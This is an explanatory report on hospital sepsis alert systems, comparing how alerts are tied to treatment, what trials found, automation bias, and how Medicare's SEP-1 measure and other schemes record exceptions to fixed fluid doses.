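A model retrained on local records can reflect old protocols. Liu and colleagues point out that a model trained in one hospital predicts disease under that hospital's protocols and for its mix of patients, so its estimates may become wrong when either changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing such models by giving a random subset of caregivers access to them and comparing patient outcomes between caregivers with and without access. This comparison measures the combined effect of the flag and the treatment that follows it, which accuracy figures don't measure.

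## What happens to care when an alert starts the protocol?

Hospitals link sepsis flags to care in very different ways, and researchers have mostly studied the looser links. In nearly all the well-known studies, a flag prompts a message, a question or a bedside visit, and a clinician then decides on treatment. None of these studies tests the arrangement Hart described, in which staff start two litres of fluid because the flag appeared. The table is ordered roughly from the loosest link to the tightest.

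| Deployment | Who receives the flag | What they must do | What they can decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, two UC San Diego emergency departments | The patient's nurse | Choose one of three answers | Telling the doctor |
| TREWS, five hospitals | The treating clinician | Confirm or dismiss sepsis | The diagnosis, and so the treatment |
| Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital | A nurse covering the whole emergency department | Review the case and phone the doctor if worried | Passing the flag on |
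| Text-page alert, wards of an academic hospital | A roving "crisis nurse" and often the patient's doctors | Go to the bedside and judge whether the patient has severe sepsis | All treatment |
| SCREEN, wards of five Saudi hospitals | The patient's nurse and doctor | Acknowledge the alert and assess the patient | The recommended tests and treatment |
| Reminder pages, Massachusetts General Hospital | A clinician who has already called sepsis likely | Read a page about missing bundle steps | Any step |
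| Deterioration alert, 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals | The rapid response team | Assess the patient | Any treatment |

### When a clinician checks the flag first

COMPOSER, the UC San Diego model that alerts emergency nurses to possible sepsis, has one of the best-known favourable results. The nurse answers each alert by reporting that no infection is suspected, that sepsis care is already under way, or that a doctor will be told immediately. Nurses chose the last answer for more than half of the alerts. In Brooks's *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* (2024), Gabriel Wardi, who helped develop the system, says that an alert "doesn't mean you start treatment", only that staff should consider it.

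Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 septic patients from before the model's launch in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5 percent died in hospital. The researchers had projected 11.4 percent from earlier data, so they estimate that there were 22 fewer deaths than expected, a relative fall of 17 percent.

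The alert probably did not produce all of the estimated benefit. The death rate before the launch was 10.3 percent, so more than half of the estimate depends on the projection that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible because the five months fell mostly in winter. But the 95 percent interval for the benefit ran from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and only one of the two hospitals clearly improved.

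The number of alerts also looks small for such a large effect. Nurses received about 235 a month, or 1,100 in total, and about one in five was correct in earlier tests. At that accuracy, about 220 patients with sepsis would have had an alert. Saving 22 of them would mean lowering their risk of death by 10 percentage points, which is nearly the entire projected death rate. The alert may have been more accurate in use than in testing, or the flagged patients may have been unusually ill. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the launch made staff more aware of sepsis, which could have helped patients who never had an alert.

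A human check can delay correct treatment as well as prevent wrong treatment. Every patient in their analysis turned out to have sepsis, so a nurse who answered that there was no suspected infection was wrong. For an 80-year-old man with typical test results, the researchers estimate that antibiotics came 14.5 hours after arrival when the nurse gave that answer, and 7.7 hours when the nurse promised to tell a doctor. Nurses presumably doubted infection in the patients who were hardest to diagnose, so some of the delay would have happened anyway.

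When TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins, raises an alert, the clinician confirms or dismisses sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of 6,877 septic patients in five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no clinician did (interval 1.7 to 5.1). But nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so they may have confirmed the obvious cases first. Chart reviewers found that patients with obvious sepsis also tend to get the complete bundle and survive.

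*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. They described working with the system rather than handing their judgment to it. Before TREWS, the hospital had a rule-based pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a short list of criteria.

Sepsis Watch has a nurse between the model and the doctor. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during the six-month pilot at Duke, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, few enough for one person to review. Compliance with the sepsis treatment bundle reportedly improved, but as of early 2024, Boussina and colleagues knew of no published effect on patients' outcomes.

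Health Data Management's *Digital alert helps speeds sepsis treatment in test at London system* describes a hospital network where the sepsis treatment plan opens in the patient's record only when a clinician confirms the suspected sepsis. The plan can then be as standardised as any bundle, since a clinician has already judged that the patient should have it.

### What randomised trials of alerts found

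At an American academic hospital, researchers randomly assigned 1,123 ward patients who met an alert's criteria to a real alert or a silent one that staff never saw. Doctors ordered new antibiotics within three hours for 35 percent of patients with the real alert and 37 percent of those with the silent one. The two groups also did not differ in deaths, transfers to intensive care or use of the full fluid dose.

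The alert had little room to improve care, because two-thirds of the patients were already on antibiotics when it appeared, and about 40 percent of the alerts were false. The hospital stopped the trial at little more than a third of its planned size to give the alert to everyone. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely at a hospital that already treats sepsis promptly.

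The researchers also asked doctors why they had departed from the hospital's advice. Of 26 doctors whose patients really had severe sepsis, two had given the full fluid dose. Most of the rest were worried about fluid overload, although only about a fifth of the trial's patients had been diagnosed with heart failure. These doctors were free to refuse, and some may have been too cautious.

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger trial, SCREEN, in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. They ran an alert silently on 45 wards, then made it visible to staff on five more wards at a time, in random order. The alert triggered when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with visible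 alerts (interval 7 to 23 percent).

The unadjusted rates were almost the same, at 3.2 percent with visible alerts and 3.1 percent without. Adjustment was necessary because wards switched to visible alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to a Critical Care Reviews summary of the trial, 11.8 percent of patients in the visible-alert group arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5.2 percent in the other group. The benefit appeared only after this adjustment, so it is less certain than if the unadjusted rates had also shown it.

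In a smaller Thai trial, septic patients were treated faster in the alert group. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68 percent of them received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 percent of those receiving standard care.

The reminder trial at Massachusetts General Hospital covered 3,269 patients whose clinicians had seen a sepsis alert and agreed that sepsis was likely. In alternate weeks, software paged the clinician if a bundle step was still missing an hour before its deadline. Of the 1,377 patients whose care was running late, 22.7 percent received the monitored steps on time in the weeks with pages and 17.1 percent in the weeks without. Death rates were 8.4 percent with pages and 8.3 percent without, though the trial was too small to show whether the extra compliance saved lives.

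The platform tracked antibiotics, cultures and lactate, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Effect of automated real-time feedback on early sepsis care* (2022). It did not track fluids. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* explains that the designers picked the steps that clinicians considered most appropriate and that software could follow. During the early rollout, clinicians completed the missing step after only 38 percent of reminder pages.

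### When the flag summons a team

The New Jersey alert that cut the risk-adjusted odds of death by 18 percent is the most automatic of these deployments. A model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, and a score above 60 sends a message to the rapid response team's phones. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). The alert hardwires only the assessment, and the team still decides what to do. A false alarm therefore leads to an unneeded visit but does not automatically give the patient fluids. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, which suggests that the teams used their discretion.

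Even with this link, most high-risk patients had no team activation. Activations rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent of high-risk stays. Pennic describes exceptions that the designers built into the software, which explain part of the gap. The software sends no message for patients who are already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, or who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

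The extra visits are unlikely to explain the whole benefit. At the original death rate, 18 percent lower odds would mean about 3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. The team was activated for only 12 more patients per 100, so about one in four of those activations would have had to save a life to account for that difference. Some patients who would have seen the team anyway probably saw it sooner. The researchers also credit staff education and greater awareness, and Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm.

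A British hospital had a similar result with a simpler system that sent abnormal vital signs to its response team. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports 173 deaths among 2,139 patients before the change and 147 among 2,263 after it. More of the team's calls led to fluids and antibiotics after the change, so alerting a team automatically can increase treatment even when a person still orders the treatment.

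*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) uses a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison. It compares patients whose scores were just above and just below the alert threshold, 963 in all. These patients should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from what happens above it. Above the threshold, an alert led to a short meeting between nurse and doctor. This was associated with an escalation rate 10.4 percentage points lower (interval 0.8 to 20.1), where escalation means a rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest. Some of this drop could be because the meeting replaced a rapid response call, not because patients stayed healthier.

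Nurses' judgment can also be an input to the model. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning score built from nurses' charting. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent with the score and 0.95 percent without it.

The nurse-led protocol at Adventist Health Glendale, the California hospital in Mednition's case study, comes closest to hardwired treatment. The hospital adopted the protocol together with Mednition's triage model, KATE, so we can't tell how much the tighter link between alert and treatment contributed to its higher SEP-1 compliance.

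### Why nobody can isolate the effect of hardwiring

Patients treated under a sepsis alert system had a 19 percent lower risk of death (interval 9 to 29 percent) and received fluid and antibiotics sooner in a meta-analysis of 22 studies, which the emergency physician Teeter summarises in *Do Sepsis Alert Systems Work?* (2024). But only one of the 22 was a randomised trial, according to the meta-analysis itself, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*. The other 21 are open to the same bias as many bundle studies, since finding milder cases lowers the death rate.

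Hospitals also tend to change several things at once. Of the 16 studies in *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis*, an earlier meta-analysis, several paired the alert with a rapid response team, and four paired it with an order set, a ready-made list of orders that a doctor can sign all at once. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* describes a project whose first phase introduced an alert, an order set and a teaching campaign at a hospital. The hospital also sent doctors weekly text messages about bundle compliance that highlighted the step they missed most. If patients did better, any of these changes could have been the reason.

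Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, also point out that trials test a model together with its workflow. One small trial in their review came close to separating the two. Shimabukuro and colleagues randomly assigned 142 intensive care patients to a new sepsis model or the hospital's existing rule-based detector. The new model's alerts went by phone to the charge nurse, who started the standard evaluation. Mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with the new model, but a trial this small cannot securely establish such a large difference. To test hardwiring, a trial would also have to compare different responses to the same alerts, and this one compared two sources of alerts.

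The reminder trial comes closest to that. Every patient had a flag that a clinician agreed with, and only the pressure to finish the bundle varied. Greater pressure increased compliance with no visible difference in deaths, but the pressure came after a human decision and did not involve fluid. The next large trial won't fill the gap either. Syfrah (2025) lists a study under way in eight Maryland hospitals that randomises units to one, both or neither of two risk scores and aims to include 150,000 patients. Its main outcome is how soon staff measure vital signs after a score rises.

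No published study separates the effect of hardwiring from the effect of the alert. A direct test would give every ward the same alert and randomly assign some wards to start the sepsis bundle by default and others to assess the patient first. It would have to count both deaths from sepsis and harm to patients without sepsis.

### Treating people who don't need it

Most alert studies include only patients who turned out to have sepsis, which leaves out nearly everyone a false alert could harm. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the effects on patients without sepsis, including unnecessary antibiotics. In their study, the share of eligible patients who received the full fluid dose on time was 59.3 percent, compared with a projected 53.9 percent. The alert may also have increased fluid for people who did not need it, but the data cannot show whether it did.

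SCREEN is more informative because it followed every patient on the wards. Among patients whose condition triggered an alert, doctors ordered fluid within 12 hours for 14.4 percent when staff could see the alert and 6.8 percent when they could not. New antibiotics during the stay were also more common when staff could see the alert, at 80.8 percent compared with 72.2 percent. This is good evidence that an alert can change treatment without triggering a hardwired protocol.

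Some complications also increased. After adjustment, the odds of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, were 30 percent higher with visible alerts, and the odds of newly needing dialysis or similar kidney support were 20 percent higher. Fluid overload or COVID-19 could have led to more dialysis. Resistant bacteria became less common, which antibiotic overuse alone would not easily explain.

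Giving antibiotics to patients without a bacterial infection is a problem even when a clinician has confirmed the alert. In the reminder trial, clinicians stopped antibiotics within 48 hours for about a third of patients, and more than two-thirds had no bacteria in any culture. Negative cultures do not rule out infection, and stopping early is often good practice. But if confirmed cases include this many doubtful ones, a protocol that treats every flagged patient would include more doubtful cases.

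There is less evidence against order sets. In the trial where alerts had no effect on antibiotic orders, only two of the 26 surveyed doctors used the order set, and most preferred to enter orders one at a time. An order set that doctors can ignore may do little harm or good. An order set becomes risky when signing it is the quickest way to satisfy a requirement and the fixed fluid dose is preselected.

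### How judgment erodes

Staff may follow a wrong alert even when no rule requires it. This tendency to accept a computer's output instead of looking for evidence oneself is called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, they were right 73 percent of the time. When they also saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points, and explanations of the model's reasoning barely helped. Clinicians at the bedside might notice cues that written cases lack, such as a catheter, but they also have less time to think.

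People find it harder to refuse an order from someone of higher rank. In a hospital experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, an unknown doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on an unfamiliar drug's label. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In a 1977 variation by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Both studies are old and small, but their results suggest that nurses are much more likely to resist a bad order when they understand the treatment and can check with someone.

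A flag complicates this because it has no clear rank. For *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins interviewed staff who used Sepsis Watch. The nurses had to phone emergency doctors, who outrank them, with warnings the doctors had not requested. Before calling, the nurses read up on the patient, and they chose their timing and wording carefully. This skilled work put a person who had examined the case between the model and the treatment. When a charge nurse passes on the flag as an instruction, as in Hart's account, a bedside nurse who disagrees has to challenge both the flag and a superior.

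Doctors who are short of time tend to choose the quickest response to an alert. Boussina and colleagues estimate that an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once. Signing a prepared order takes less time than checking a chart for heart failure. Policies that require staff to work up every alert, including false ones, leave even less time for other patients.

Such policies do keep staff from ignoring alerts. Nurses and doctors in SCREEN, who were expected to acknowledge and document alerts, acknowledged more than 70 percent of them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites another health system where staff acknowledged only 13 percent of sepsis alerts in 2023. But acknowledging an alert takes one click, so a hospital learns little from the acknowledgment rate about whether anyone considered the patient.

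Scores can influence doctors without an alert. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 66 emergency doctors to receive either prompt feedback from a language model on whether their cases passed SEP-1 or the usual reporting. Compliance was 82.9 percent with the feedback and 70.1 percent without it, with no significant difference in deaths. The largest change was in the fluid step, which failed in 1.7 percent of cases with feedback and 13.2 percent without. The doctors may have given more fluid, or they may only have become better at documenting why they gave less. The pass rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters a great deal for patients with weak hearts. About one patient in six in the trial had chronic heart failure, and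 the same share had chronic kidney disease.

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as failing this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review. The 2022 version gave an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of a regulated device.

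The FDA can examine how accurate an alert is and what its maker intends it for, but it does not regulate the practice of medicine. So the hospital's committee decides whether staff respond to the alert by sending a nurse to the bedside or by giving two litres of fluid.

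## How are exceptions recorded, and what does recording them do?

A hospital committee that wants its sepsis protocol to allow exceptions also has to consider how Medicare will score them. For about the first six years of SEP-1, Medicare's sepsis measure, a doctor's medical reason for giving less than the fixed fluid dose did not affect the score. The manual for early 2018, quoted in Sepsis Alliance's *SEP 1 Core Measure*, requires 30 millilitres per kilogram for septic shock and mentions no smaller volume.

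A case could be excluded from the measure for other reasons, such as the patient refusing treatment. In a briefing for hospitals, CMS (2019) accepted a note that a patient was "uncooperative, yelling and screaming at staff", because such behaviour would prevent blood draws and infusions. A note that the patient's heart was failing did not exclude the case.

Erica Remer, an emergency physician who advises hospitals on documentation, describes the resulting dilemma in ICD10monitor's *Important Update*. A doctor could give the full dose and risk harming the patient, or give less and fail the measure. Remer pointed to a "loophole" in which the doctor could explain the risk to a patient with a weak heart or failing kidneys, say that declining the fluid was an option, and record the refusal. This would be ordinary informed consent if the doctor had no stake in the answer, but a refusal let the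 doctor give less fluid without failing the measure. The loophole also requires someone who can answer, and patients in shock are often confused.

Albritton and Witt (2021), in *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, consider a note in which a physician declines the full dose on the patient's behalf, "as the authorized patient advocate". The case still fails unless the physician has legal authority to decide for that patient.

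### How the allowance grew

Noel Albritton and Jennifer Witt, nurses who work for the contractor that maintains SEP-1, explain changes to the manual in a series of briefings. The manual first allowed a smaller dose in mid-2021, a few months earlier than Remer's article suggests, and only if the doctor wrote that the full dose would harm the patient. The patient also had to have advanced heart failure or advanced kidney disease, with the stage documented, or receive part of the volume as a colloid, a fluid such as albumin. Albritton and Witt explained that the research on fluid was inconsistent, so clinicians should be able to fit the dose to the patient.

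According to Albritton and Witt (2022), from January 2022 the doctor no longer had to give the stage of the disease or state that the full dose would do harm, and the list of reasons became a list of examples. The 2021 rule covered only exceptions that somebody had foreseen and written down, while the 2022 rule also covers unforeseen ones, as long as a clinician notices and describes them.

| Patients discharged | Who writes the reason | Accepted reasons for a smaller dose |
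|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2021 | Nobody | None |
| Second half of 2021 | The clinician who ordered the fluid | Advanced heart or kidney disease, or part of the volume given as colloid |
| 2022 to 2024 | The clinician who ordered the fluid | Any stated reason |
| 2025 | Any doctor, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant | Any stated reason |

The manual keeps changing. Version 5.18, for 2026 discharges, removes an exclusion for COVID-19, according to CMS's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025). eCQI Resource Center's *National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures updated Specifications Manual* announces further sepsis guidance for 2027. The conditions below are those for 2025 discharges, as Albritton and Witt (2025) set them out, with timing and infusion rules from their 2024 briefing. Details may have changed since.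 A smaller dose passes if:

1. A doctor, an advanced practice nurse (who has extra training and can order treatment) or a physician assistant orders it as a definite amount, such as 1,500 millilitres or 25 millilitres per kilogram.
2. One of these clinicians writes both the amount and a reason for it in a single place, such as one note or the comment on the order.
3. The order and the start of the infusion both fall between six hours before and three hours after the trigger, which is either low blood pressure or septic shock, whichever comes first.
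4. The fluid runs faster than 125 millilitres an hour, and the chart shows that all of it went in.

The manual's examples of reasons are concern about fluid overload, heart failure, kidney failure, blood pressure that recovered with less fluid, and the use of colloids. An order within 10 percent of the full dose needs no reason.

### One patient, two scores

This patient is invented, but the scoring follows the contractor's answers to hospitals. A man with chronic kidney disease weighs 80 kilograms, so his fixed fluid dose is 2,400 millilitres. His blood pressure drops at 15:00. At 15:10 a doctor orders 1,000 millilitres of saline over one hour, and a nurse gives it from 15:15 to 16:15. He gets every other step of the bundle on time.

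In one version of the man's chart, the doctor adds a comment to the order: "Limit to 1,000 mL due to kidney disease." Because the comment gives both the amount and the reason, 1,000 mL becomes the target. The man received that amount, so the case passes.

In the other version, the order has no comment. The doctor's progress note reads, "Kidney disease, so limiting fluids." Anyone reading the chart would understand why the man received less fluid. But Albritton and Witt (2025) told hospitals that a reviewer cannot combine an amount in the order with a reason in the note. The target therefore goes back to 2,400 millilitres. The man received less than half of that, so the fluid step fails, and because scoring is all-or-nothing, the whole case fails.

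Wording can also change the measure's fluid target. For an obese patient, a clinician may base the dose on ideal weight. In one of the 2024 examples, a physician assistant does this for a patient who weighs 125 kilograms and has an ideal weight of 75, but records a body mass index of 29. The index has to be above 30, so the target stays at 3,750 millilitres instead of dropping to 2,250. But Albritton and Witt (2024) also say that ideal weight is acceptable if a doctor writes that the patient is obese, even when a nurse has recorded an index below 30.

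A case can also fail when the patient received plenty of fluid. Albritton and Witt (2024) describe a patient who needed 2,610 millilitres. An ambulance crew started one litre and the hospital gave two more, but the crew recorded no rate, duration or finishing time. The reviewer therefore has to ignore the ambulance's litre, and the case fails. If hospital staff had noticed the missing details early enough, the simplest way to pass would have been to give more fluid.

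Reviewers do not judge whether the stated reason is sound. The 2024 briefing accepts "Ordering 250 mL due to pneumonia", although pneumonia is a common cause of sepsis and doesn't by itself make fluid dangerous. But a doctor fails the measure by writing "0 millilitres" for a patient with congestive heart failure, even with fluid overload noted as a concern, because zero is not a volume anyone can order or infuse.

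Rejecting zero fluid can be defended on clinical grounds. Albritton and Witt said in 2022 that the allowance was not meant to accept giving no fluid to patients in septic shock, and no large trial has shown that to be safe in adults. But the rule sets no minimum. In the 2024 question session, a hospital asked about a doctor who was reluctant to give any fluid to a patient with heart failure. The doctor could name 100 millilitres as the target, give the reason, and count the 100 millilitres used to deliver an intravenous antibiotic. This passes if the fluid runs fast enough. An order for no extra fluid fails, even though the patient's treatment may be the same.

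A doctor who wants to give no fluid has one other medical ground for excluding the case from the measure. The chart must show that nobody ordered fluid because measurements of the heart's output indicated that the patient would not respond to it, but the chart need not include the measurements. This exclusion does not cover patients, perhaps including many on dialysis, who would respond to fluid but could not tolerate it.

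The patient in Hart's account would have been difficult to score under these rules, assuming she met the criteria for SEP-1. In the version where the doctor ordered only dopamine, she received no fluid, so the fluid step would have failed unless there was a refusal or a measurement. In the version with a slow infusion, the result would have depended on the rate and on what the doctor wrote. At 125 millilitres an hour or less, none of the fluid would have counted.

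### Who can create an exception

Hart could not have created the exception himself. A bedside nurse can notice the dialysis catheter, stop the infusion and write a note, but the smaller dose is accepted as an exception only if a doctor, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant orders it and one of them records the reason. According to Albritton and Witt (2024), nurses' notes count when the patient refuses fluid or when measurements show that fluid would not help.

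There is good reason to leave the dose to people licensed to order it, but the measure is less strict about who can bring a patient into it. In the 2025 briefing, a hospital asked about a triage nurse's note that the family thought the patient had a urinary infection. Albritton answered that the note was acceptable evidence of a suspected infection, one of the three criteria for severe sepsis. A nurse's record of a relative's guess can therefore help start the clock, but the nurse's own observation that the patient is on dialysis cannot reduce the dose.

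Since 2025, a clinician's order for an approved sepsis blood test also counts as a suspicion of infection, whatever the result. The briefing's example is a ready-made emergency department order set that includes the test. If a flag prompts a doctor to sign such a set, the signed order is part of the evidence that the patient belongs in the measure.

### Has the allowance changed care?

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often hospitals use the allowance, or on whether patients with heart or kidney failure have received less fluid since 2022. The measure's coding makes this hard to determine. When a smaller dose qualifies, it becomes the target, and the reviewer enters the same answer as for a patient who received the full 30 millilitres per kilogram. A rise in the pass rate could therefore mean that more patients got the full dose, or that more doctors explained why they gave less.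 The trial that gave emergency doctors feedback on their SEP-1 cases did not resolve this question either.

Hospitals may need to make many exceptions. Remer cites a 2021 study by Litell, Guirgis and colleagues in which 19 to 36 percent of emergency patients who met sepsis criteria had at least one plausible risk factor for harm from a large volume of fluid. The study did not examine whether fluid harmed them, and research on heart failure suggests that many such patients do well with the full dose. Still, if a quarter of those at risk needed less, a hospital would have to make an exception for roughly 5 to 9 percent of all emergency patients who meet sepsis criteria.

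The allowance has no effect on a hardwired protocol until somebody rewrites it. If a hospital's instructions require nurses to give the full dose and list no exclusions, a patient with a weak heart will get that dose, even though Medicare would have accepted less. Remer urged hospitals to change their order sets for this reason.

Doctors record exceptions at different points in treatment, depending on the hospital. In Houston Methodist's *Sepsis Order Sets Updated*, before the infusion begins, the doctor chooses the fluid and amount, indicates whether the dose is 30 millilitres per kilogram and, if not, picks a reason from a list. At LLUMC, a Californian university hospital, an alert prompts the doctor to finish the full dose, document an exclusion, or record an ultrasound or leg-raise test. If the patient's blood pressure recovers after the first 1,500 millilitres, the doctor can then enter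 the recovery as the reason for not giving the full dose.

This difference in timing matters more than the wording of the form. A reason entered before the fluid is given can free the nurse to depart from the default, while one entered afterwards can only excuse what was already done. SEP-1 accepts both and sets no deadline for the explanation, so the doctor in the second version of the invented chart could still make the case pass later in the stay with a note that gives both the amount and the reason. In one of the 2025 examples, a patient received 500 millilitres between 9:35 and 10:35. At 11:30 a different clinician wrote that the low blood pressure had resolved after 500 millilitres, and the case met the target.

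Late explanations can be honest. In an emergency, it is better to treat first and write later, and a doctor often learns only from the patient's response that less fluid was enough. But being able to justify an exception afterwards helps only if someone at the bedside already felt free to depart from the protocol. It doesn't help a nurse who believes the dose is compulsory, even though a doctor may fill in a form two days later.

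### Exceptions that affect pay

Britain has run a much larger test of letting doctors decide which patients are counted. Since 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid family practices partly according to the share of eligible patients who receive recommended care. Exception reporting let a practice remove a patient from this calculation if, for example, a drug was unsuitable, or the patient was dying, declined treatment or ignored repeated invitations. England renamed these exceptions "personalised care adjustments" in 2019.

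Excepting patients who miss a target raises a practice's score. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with diabetes and 70 reach the target. If the practice excepts 10 of the other 30, its result rises from 70 percent to 70 out of 90, or 78 percent, with no change in anyone's treatment. Exceptions protect patients from doctors who would otherwise press an unsuitable drug on them to earn the money, but they also let a practice hide patients it failed to treat.

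In a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Tim Doran and colleagues examined how 8,105 English practices used exceptions in 2005–06. The median practice excluded 5.3 percent of patients, and half of all practices excluded between 4.0 and 6.9 percent. Doctors made the most exceptions for treatments and for targets such as blood pressure levels, and the fewest for routine checks. Honest use should produce this pattern, since many more patients have a reason to avoid a drug than a blood pressure reading. The researchers estimated that exceptions accounted for about 1.5 percent of the scheme's cost and found little evidence of widespread gaming.

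That finding does not rule out some gaming. The recorded characteristics of patients and practices explained only 2.7 percent of the variation in exception rates. The rest could come from local habits, unmeasured illness or manipulation. In the scheme's first year, about 1 percent of practices excluded more than 15 percent of their patients. Using Scottish data, Hugh Gravelle and colleagues reported in 2010 that practices with more money to gain from a higher score tended to make more exceptions the following year, which is hard to explain by patients' health alone.

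The British scheme also paid practices in full on most indicators before they reached 100 percent. SEP-1, which scores individual cases, has no such margin. A British practice could therefore leave a few patients untreated for good reasons without recording them as exceptions, and had less need to argue over each case. This margin only works for a score that combines many patients, and it gives clinicians no guidance on which patients should be the exceptions.

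### What happens when colleagues read the reasons

In a study published in 2010, Stephen Persell and colleagues gave physicians in a large American internal medicine practice a computer tool for recording why a patient should not receive recommended care, across 16 measures of prevention and chronic disease. The physicians recorded 650 exceptions in seven months and gave no medical reason for 36 of them. A panel of their peers reviewed the other 614 and judged 93.6 percent appropriate, 3.1 percent inappropriate and 3.3 percent uncertain.

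The panel told the physicians about the 19 inappropriate exceptions, and in 8 cases the physician changed the patient's treatment. Some of the errors were misconceptions about when a treatment is unsafe, which an automatic count of exceptions would not have revealed. Each review took less than five minutes, but the panel had to read dozens of exceptions for every change in care.

No payment depended on these exceptions, and the physicians knew that colleagues might read them. Doctors under pressure to improve a SEP-1 score might be less careful, and SEP-1's reviewers check only that a reason exists. Still, the study suggests that doctors who depart from a guideline can usually give a defensible reason when asked, and that reviewing a sample can catch mistakes and discourage careless use of exceptions.

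### Reasons typed to dismiss an alert

Prescribing software produces far more exceptions than either scheme. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact, or a drug the patient may be allergic to, an alert appears, and many systems ask for a reason before the doctor can continue. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. At such rates, entering a reason becomes a routine part of ordering.

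In a 2013 study, Sarah Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 interaction alerts that primary care clinicians had overridden, and judged 68 percent of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate ones, the clinician's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed that only 43 of those patients were monitored. Giving that reason had let the order through, and no one had made sure that the clinician did the monitoring.

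In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested whether making clinicians respond to an alert changes what they prescribe. When clinicians ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common type of painkiller that can cause bleeding, one group saw a standard alert and the other saw a customised alert that they had to answer. Clinicians dropped the order after 25 percent of the customised alerts and 28 percent of the standard ones, so requiring an answer had no detectable benefit.

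A written reason can still change behaviour if other people will see it. In a trial published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues tried to reduce the use of antibiotics for infections they do not help, such as colds, in 47 American primary care practices. In some practices, a clinician who prescribed one was asked to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record showed that no justification was given. Unnecessary prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more in these practices than in those without the intervention.

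In Meeker's trial, clinicians had to explain giving a treatment that the patient probably did not need, whereas SEP-1 and protocols like UCLA's require a reason only when a doctor withholds fluid. If having to give a visible justification discourages a choice, these rules will push doctors towards the full dose. Asking for a brief reason whether doctors give or withhold fluid would remove that bias, but they would have to type more.

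### When the computer nearly refuses

In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), Strom's group also tested a much stronger barrier, an alert that almost completely blocked the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The latter is an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either the alert or usual practice.

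The barrier worked as intended. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 percent of alerts in the blocked group (111 of 194), compared with 14 percent in the other group (20 of 148). But the trial ended early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2 percent, but the trial did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so it can't show whether the block did more harm than good overall. Its main result also measured prescribing, and abandoning an order does not always benefit the patient. The trial does show that the same block can stop many doubtful orders and delay a few urgent ones, because the software could not distinguish between them.

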